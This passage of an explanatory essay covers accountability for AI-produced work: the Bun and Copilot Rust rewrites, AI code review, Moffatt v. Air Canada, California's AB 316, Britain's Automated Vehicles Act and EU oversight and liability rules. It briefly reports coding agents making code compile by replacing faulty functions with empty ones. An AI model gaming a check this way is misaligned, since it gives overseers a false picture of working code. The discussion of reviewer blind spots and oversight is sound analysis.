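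GitHub, which hosts software projects, did something similar with the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Most of the figures for GitHub below come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
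|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig before the rewrite | Over 800,000 lines of Rust after it |
| Time | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | Everything at once | One component per pull request |

GitHub used the figure of one engineer in its publicity, but this understates the human work. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's teammates reviewed the code and built the connections to other software.

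A rewrite suits agents because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Bun's tests were also unusually useful because they were written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version exactly as they had tested the Zig one. On one operating system they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner didn't delete or skip any of them, and he confirmed that they were running. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. He merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

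The speed of Bun's rewrite also helped. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because other programmers keep adding features to the old version. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left the old version barely any time to change. GitHub took longer but replaced one part at a time and shipped 135 releases, so any mistake could show up while most of the old program was still in place.

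Sumner's main job was to watch how the agents worked. At one point he wanted the code to compile (translate into a program the computer could run), and the agents made it compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He addressed the cause instead of repairing the functions by hand, and Toyota's workers did the same when they traced a defect back to its source.

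Bun's rewrite still introduced 19 known errors, all of which the team has since fixed. One was a setting that an agent had marked as temporary in a comment but never replaced. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. But the new version also fixes 128 older bugs, and it has been heavily used because Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed this by inspecting his own copy.

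None of this would have helped much with the Amazon outages. A test suite checks whether a program behaves as its authors expected, but a company has to block the deletion of a live system before it happens. The bad advice in March came from an outdated reference, whereas the old version of Bun was a reliable guide to what the new one should do.

### When one AI reviews another

Two more copies of Claude reviewed every change to Bun before the agents saved it. Sumner gave each reviewer the change but not the writer's reasoning, and told it to assume that the code was wrong. The reviewers caught errors such as code that compiled and looked plausible but released memory that another component still needed.

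Hiding the writer's reasoning keeps it from persuading the reviewer, but copies of one model still share their training and may overlook the same things. Suppose a program has 100 errors and one AI reviewer finds 80. If a second reviewer finds 80% independently, only four errors remain. But suppose that 15 of the 100 are of a kind that the model never notices, and that each copy finds 80 of the other 85. Then

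| Reviewers | Errors that remain |
|---|---|
| One copy | 20 |
| Two copies | 15.3 |
| Three copies | 15.0 |
| Two copies and a different check that finds half of all errors | 7.6 |

A third copy of the same AI reviewer is almost useless, while a different and much weaker check halves the number of errors. This is a good reason to combine AI reviewers with tests, a person or another company's model.

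Sumner's account does not show how large the shared blind spot is. The 19 errors got past the AI reviewers and the tests, but most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust and behaves differently, so a human reader might have missed them too. A better measure would be the number of errors that the reviewers missed and the tests caught, which he does not give.

Some automated checks avoid the problem because they don't rely on a model's assessment. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and compares the results. It also plants errors to find out whether the tests catch them. At the ride company Uber, AI agents have removed more than a million lines of unused code along with 16,000 obsolete feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off. That averages about 62 lines per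 flag, few enough for a person to read. According to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026), a separate system validates each change before it goes to the team that owns the code.

New features are harder to review because no old program defines the right result. Suppose the shop asks for "three months interest-free" on its instalment plan, meaning that interest starts in the fourth month, but the agent takes it to mean three payments with no interest at all. The agent writes the code and tests to match, and every test passes. An AI reviewer given the same request may well make the same assumption. The person who asked for the feature could catch the mistake in a minute by trying it out, without reading any code. Automated review therefore saves more human time in checking that a program still works as before than in deciding what it should do.

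### Signing for code nobody has read

Sumner's change added just over a million lines to Bun. At 500 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful reading, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them. Reading nonstop for all 11 days, or 264 hours, he could have read no more than 13%. GitHub's rewrite went through 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). If those contained all the new code, they averaged at least 6,250 lines each, which would take more than 12 hours to read at the same pace. Jovanović states that no human read all of it.

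In a similar case, OpenAI reports that three of its engineers used agents to produce about a million lines of code in five months, merging roughly 1,500 pull requests. If they had split the reading evenly and read 500 lines an hour, each would have spent almost 17 of about 22 working weeks on it. In an account of a talk about its coding agent, OpenAI describes keeping people "fully accountable for every line that ships". That is possible, because an engineer can be required to explain a line she never read, but her sign-off can no longer mean that she read the code and found it correct.

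Sign-off can mean that the person approving the code has good evidence it works. Before merging, Sumner checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, read a lot of the old and new code side by side, and tried the program himself. He treated merging and releasing as separate decisions because he was confident enough to merge but not yet to release. He had chosen the method and could change it or abandon the rewrite at any point, so it is fair to hold him accountable for the 19 errors even though he did not write them.

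A senior engineer who approves 20 changes a day for other people has much less control. She did not choose the agents or their permissions, and she may not know which tests ran. Her company would learn more from her approval if she recorded what she had checked. She might note that the tests covered the new feature, that she had read the payment code and that the team could restore the old version within minutes. After an outage, investigators could judge whether those checks were reasonable for that change.

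## Three legal answers: the firm, a named company or a human overseer

An engineer's sign-off can show her company what she checked, but a customer who loses money because of the software needs to know whom to sue, and a prosecutor needs to know whom to charge. Courts and legislatures have tried three answers: holding the firm that uses an AI system answerable for it, naming a responsible company before the system goes into use, and requiring a person to oversee it.

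### The firm that uses the AI

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for a refund within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, even after an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

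Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result.

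Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers replied that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The two flights cost $1,630.36 and would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare, so the damages were the difference, $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

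The case is famous for the idea that a chatbot is a "separate legal entity". Rivers used those words to summarize what the airline's argument amounted to, but later accounts attribute them to Air Canada itself. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes one such account, a BBC report, at length.

The decision does not bind other courts or make a company liable for every mistake its chatbot makes. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline had told him nothing about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot against its own fare rules would have a better defence. Still, Rivers considered whether the company had been careless, not whether any one employee had. Moffatt had also telephoned an Air Canada representative that day to ask about the size of the discount,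 and nobody tried to blame that person.

California has since turned part of this reasoning into a statute. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In a civil case over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

The law changes less than it may seem to. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with that argument, and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. According to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), the final version lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

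Foreseeability could bring much of the old argument back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor users can foresee, which makes it hard for courts to apply ordinary ideas of blame. A company can no longer defend itself by saying that the AI did it, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. Matthias called this situation a responsibility gap. His critics' reply applies here too, since a company can be at fault for using an unpredictable system at all.

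AB 316 also leaves open how to divide a loss. If a shop uses a chatbot that another company built and a third company adapted, all three lose the defence, but each can still blame the other two or the employee who was supposed to check the chatbot's answers.

### A company named in advance

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles more of these questions before an accident happens. It lets the transport secretary authorise a car to drive itself in specified places and conditions if it can do so safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, that is generally responsible for keeping the car up to that standard. A public register names the entity.

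A car commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were driving. The regulator does not need to show that anyone intended the infraction or knew about it. An infraction is enough for the government to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also allows fines for companies that break regulatory requirements, and makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

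The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. She is then immune from prosecution for the way it drives. Suppose she commutes in a car with authorisation for motorways:

| Stage of the journey | Her position | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| She drives to the motorway | Liable like any driver | No responsibility for her driving |
| She switches on self-driving | Immune for the way the car drives | Faces regulatory action for infractions |
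| The car issues a "transition demand" to take over | Still immune until the transition period ends | Must keep the car driving safely in the meantime |
| She takes control | Liable for her own driving | Faces regulatory action for what the car did before she took over |
| The period ends and she has not responded | Loses her immunity, with one exception | Must ensure that the car deals safely with her failure to respond |

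The transition period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control, and she must be able to perceive the demand even if, for example, she is deaf. Unlike the autopilot rules that Elish criticised, the Act also requires the car to cope if the handover fails.

The Act also covers bad handovers. Suppose the car drifts towards a barrier, she takes over, and a collision follows a second later. She remains immune if the collision results from what the car did and her own driving did not fall below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. A court therefore has to consider what she could have done in that second. Avery's mock jurors tended to skip this question when they put most of the fault on the person.

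If she sleeps through the demand, she can be liable for what happens after the period ends. She keeps her immunity, however, for an offence that results from the car's failure to act safely when she doesn't respond, for instance if it carries on at full speed into a queue of traffic. But if the car stops in the way it was designed and approved to and blocks the road, she may be liable for the obstruction.

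She must be fit to drive throughout and may not use a hand-held phone, and the immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to, but keeps it if the car lets her switch on self-driving in the wrong place without tampering. Tesla blamed the driver in Florida, but under this rule the company could not blame her for a restriction it had left out.

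The immunity's weak point is that she has to prove she was the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended. The car's data will usually settle both questions, but the company controls the data and may have an interest in showing that the demand came early enough. The Act allows the government to make rules on collecting and sharing this data, and the immunity will be much less useful if drivers cannot get it quickly.

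The immunity covers only criminal law. Compensation comes under an earlier act, from 2018, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) explains. The car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer or a software supplier. An injured pedestrian can therefore be paid without first finding out whether a sensor, a software update or a sleeping commuter caused the accident.

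A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so it needs a licensed operator as well as a self-driving entity. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If a remote agent gives a car a wrong answer, as in Austin, it may be unclear whether the error is a driving fault or a poor response to a problem. The distinction matters less if one company holds both roles. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame, as the BEA does for aircraft.

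### What is in force in Britain

Almost none of this protects anyone yet, because the government cannot authorise a self-driving car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. In June 2026, Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, announced a consultation on a draft and said the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

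The draft requires cars to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), acknowledges that members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. It leaves the safety of handovers to later rules. Those rules will determine how long a commuter has to wake up and take control, and therefore how much her immunity protects her.

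Since 15 May 2026, one part of the Act has let the government grant permits for automated passenger services, including trials without a driver. But by early September no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under the ordinary rules for minicabs. A licensed driver sits in each car, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the whole journey. These drivers therefore have much the same job as Uber's safety driver in Tempe.

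Permits in London also need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that the authority had given no date for publishing guidance on when it would consent. The committee had also heard no convincing plan for passengers who fall ill or are assaulted in a driverless car. Making a company answerable for the driving does not provide for a driver's other duties, such as helping these passengers.

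### A human overseer

The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of system, including AI that sorts job applications, assesses loan applicants or marks exams. For these "high-risk" uses, Article 14 requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

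Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that uses AI to assess loans, for example, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The duties fall on the supplier and the bank, so an overseer who misses an error does not break the AI Act herself, though her employer can still discipline her.

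These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

California's legislature passed a narrower bill in 2026, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and would require a person to "corroborate" the system's output if the employer relied primarily on it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If Amazon's software flagged a picker as too slow, a manager would have to confirm the warning. The bill's value would depend on what counts as corroboration, since a manager who only checks that the software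 calculated the pick rate correctly will confirm almost every warning.

### Whether overseers catch the errors

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies require of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule the algorithm they often make the decision worse.

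Green's second argument is that requiring human oversight helps institutions justify using flawed algorithms. If a government agency wants to use one to decide who gets bail or benefits, promising that an official will review each decision makes the plan sound acceptable. The agency gets to use the algorithm, its supplier gets paid, and the official becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had little chance of catching. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could review that case before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

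The first argument has strong support, including from the chest X-ray experiment. The second is harder to test, because nobody knows how many of these agencies would have given up their algorithms if they could not promise human review. Some might have used them without any review.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in two areas that the AI Act covers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was programmed to be fair, and the other was generic and discriminated.

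The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when the AI was fair, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

That result is less surprising when one considers what a single reviewer can see. Suppose an AI system recommends 60% of qualified men and 50% of equally qualified women. No single recommendation looks wrong. A recruiter who sees 50 men and 50 women will find a gap of about 10 percentage points, but chance alone typically produces a gap of

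√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.10, or 10 points

so she can't tell whether the system is biased. Her employer, with records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, would expect chance to produce a gap of only about 2 points. A gap of 10 would be strong evidence of bias.

### The case for keeping oversight duties

This calculation also suggests a defence of the AI Act, because its oversight rules require more than having a person review each recommendation. The bank or employer must also monitor the system and keep logs, so it has the records to find a pattern that its recruiters cannot see. The Joint Research Centre's experiment tested the reviewers but not this kind of monitoring.

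Article 14 also begins with the design. A supplier would be breaking the law if it left the overseers of a high-risk AI system without a crucial reading, as the designers of Three Mile Island's control room left its operators. An overseer who cannot interpret the output, or who lacks the authority to reject it, would have grounds to complain before anything went wrong.

The requirement that overseers know the system's limits also has some experimental support. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, warning people about errors made them check more. A person who can stop a system is useful even if she misses most ordinary errors, because some failures are obvious to anyone who looks, such as a program suddenly rejecting every applicant from one town.

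None of this guarantees that oversight will work. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a bank could train her and give her a stop button but still assign her 400 applications a day. Regulators could get much of what Green wants by requiring the bank to plant known errors among the recommendations and report how many its overseers find. If they find only one in ten, the bank should not be allowed to count their review as a safeguard.

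### Who compensates the victim in Europe

The AI Act does not give people harmed by an AI system a right to compensation. The Commission proposed two directives in 2022 to make claims easier, but only one became law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sued a supplier or user for negligence. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, presumed that it had broken its duty of care. The directive would also have made causation easier to prove. Once a claimant had shown that the company was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI's output and that the output had led to the harm, the court could in many cases have presumed that the fault caused the output, though the company could have tried to disprove this. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal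 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The loss to mixed teams is limited. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive did not need to cover harm from a human decision in which AI had only supplied information or advice, because a claimant could trace such harm to the person. By that reasoning, an applicant whom software rejected automatically could have used the new rules, but one whom a recruiter rejected on the software's advice could not, so adding an overseer would have made the claim harder. The Joint Research Centre's results cast doubt on this reasoning, because the recruiters' decisions depended on which AI advised them.

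The revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its main change is that software, including AI, counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a business. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A manufacturer that keeps control of its software after the sale can be liable for a faulty update.

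The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone with a head injury from a defective robot could claim under it, but Moffatt could not, because the chatbot's mistake cost him only money. A rejected job applicant could not claim either and would have to rely on national law.

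A manufacturer also has to pay a victim in full even if a third party, such as an inattentive operator, shared the fault. It can then seek a contribution from that party. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages.

### Who can prevent the harm, insure it and prove it

The three answers place the burden on different people, and those people differ in what they can do about it:

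| | Prevent the harm | Insure it | Prove what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can change the model and the interface | Can spread the cost over all customers | Has the design and test records |
| Firm that uses the AI | Can choose the task, the staffing and the pace, or stop using the system | Can spread the cost over its own customers | Has the records of use |
| Overseer | Can catch some individual errors, given time and information | Can cover very little from her wages | Knows what she saw, but may not control the logs |
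| Victim | Can usually do nothing | May have a policy of their own | Knows the harm, but often not its cause |

The developer can usually do the most to prevent errors that recur for every customer, while the firm is better placed to prevent those that come from how it uses the system. Air Canada could have compared its chatbot's answers with its own fare rules, which the maker of a general chatbot might never have seen. The British answer fits self-driving cars well because the developer can do the most to prevent their errors. It fits office software less well, since a supplier named in advance can't know that a bank will give one overseer 400 applications a day.

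The insurance argument more clearly favours making companies liable. A robotaxi service with 10 million journeys a year and one serious accident per million, each costing £2 million, would expect ten accidents a year and could cover them by adding £2 to each fare. The number of accidents would typically vary by about three (√10), so a bad year might cost £26 million instead of £20 million. A remote agent who helped with 10,000 of those journeys would have only a 1% chance of being involved in an accident, but a £2 million bill would ruin her.

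Victims most need the law's help with proof. Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. When Air Canada disputed the amount without offering figures, Rivers observed that the airline was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been, and he accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight. The Product Liability Directive applies similar reasoning to companies that withhold technical evidence. A rejected job applicant has no screenshot because she sees only the rejection, not the recommendation behind it. A user-in-charge may know that the car warned her too late, but the timing is recorded in the company's data. In both cases, the company that has the records should have to produce them, and if it does not, the court should assume that they support the victim's claim.
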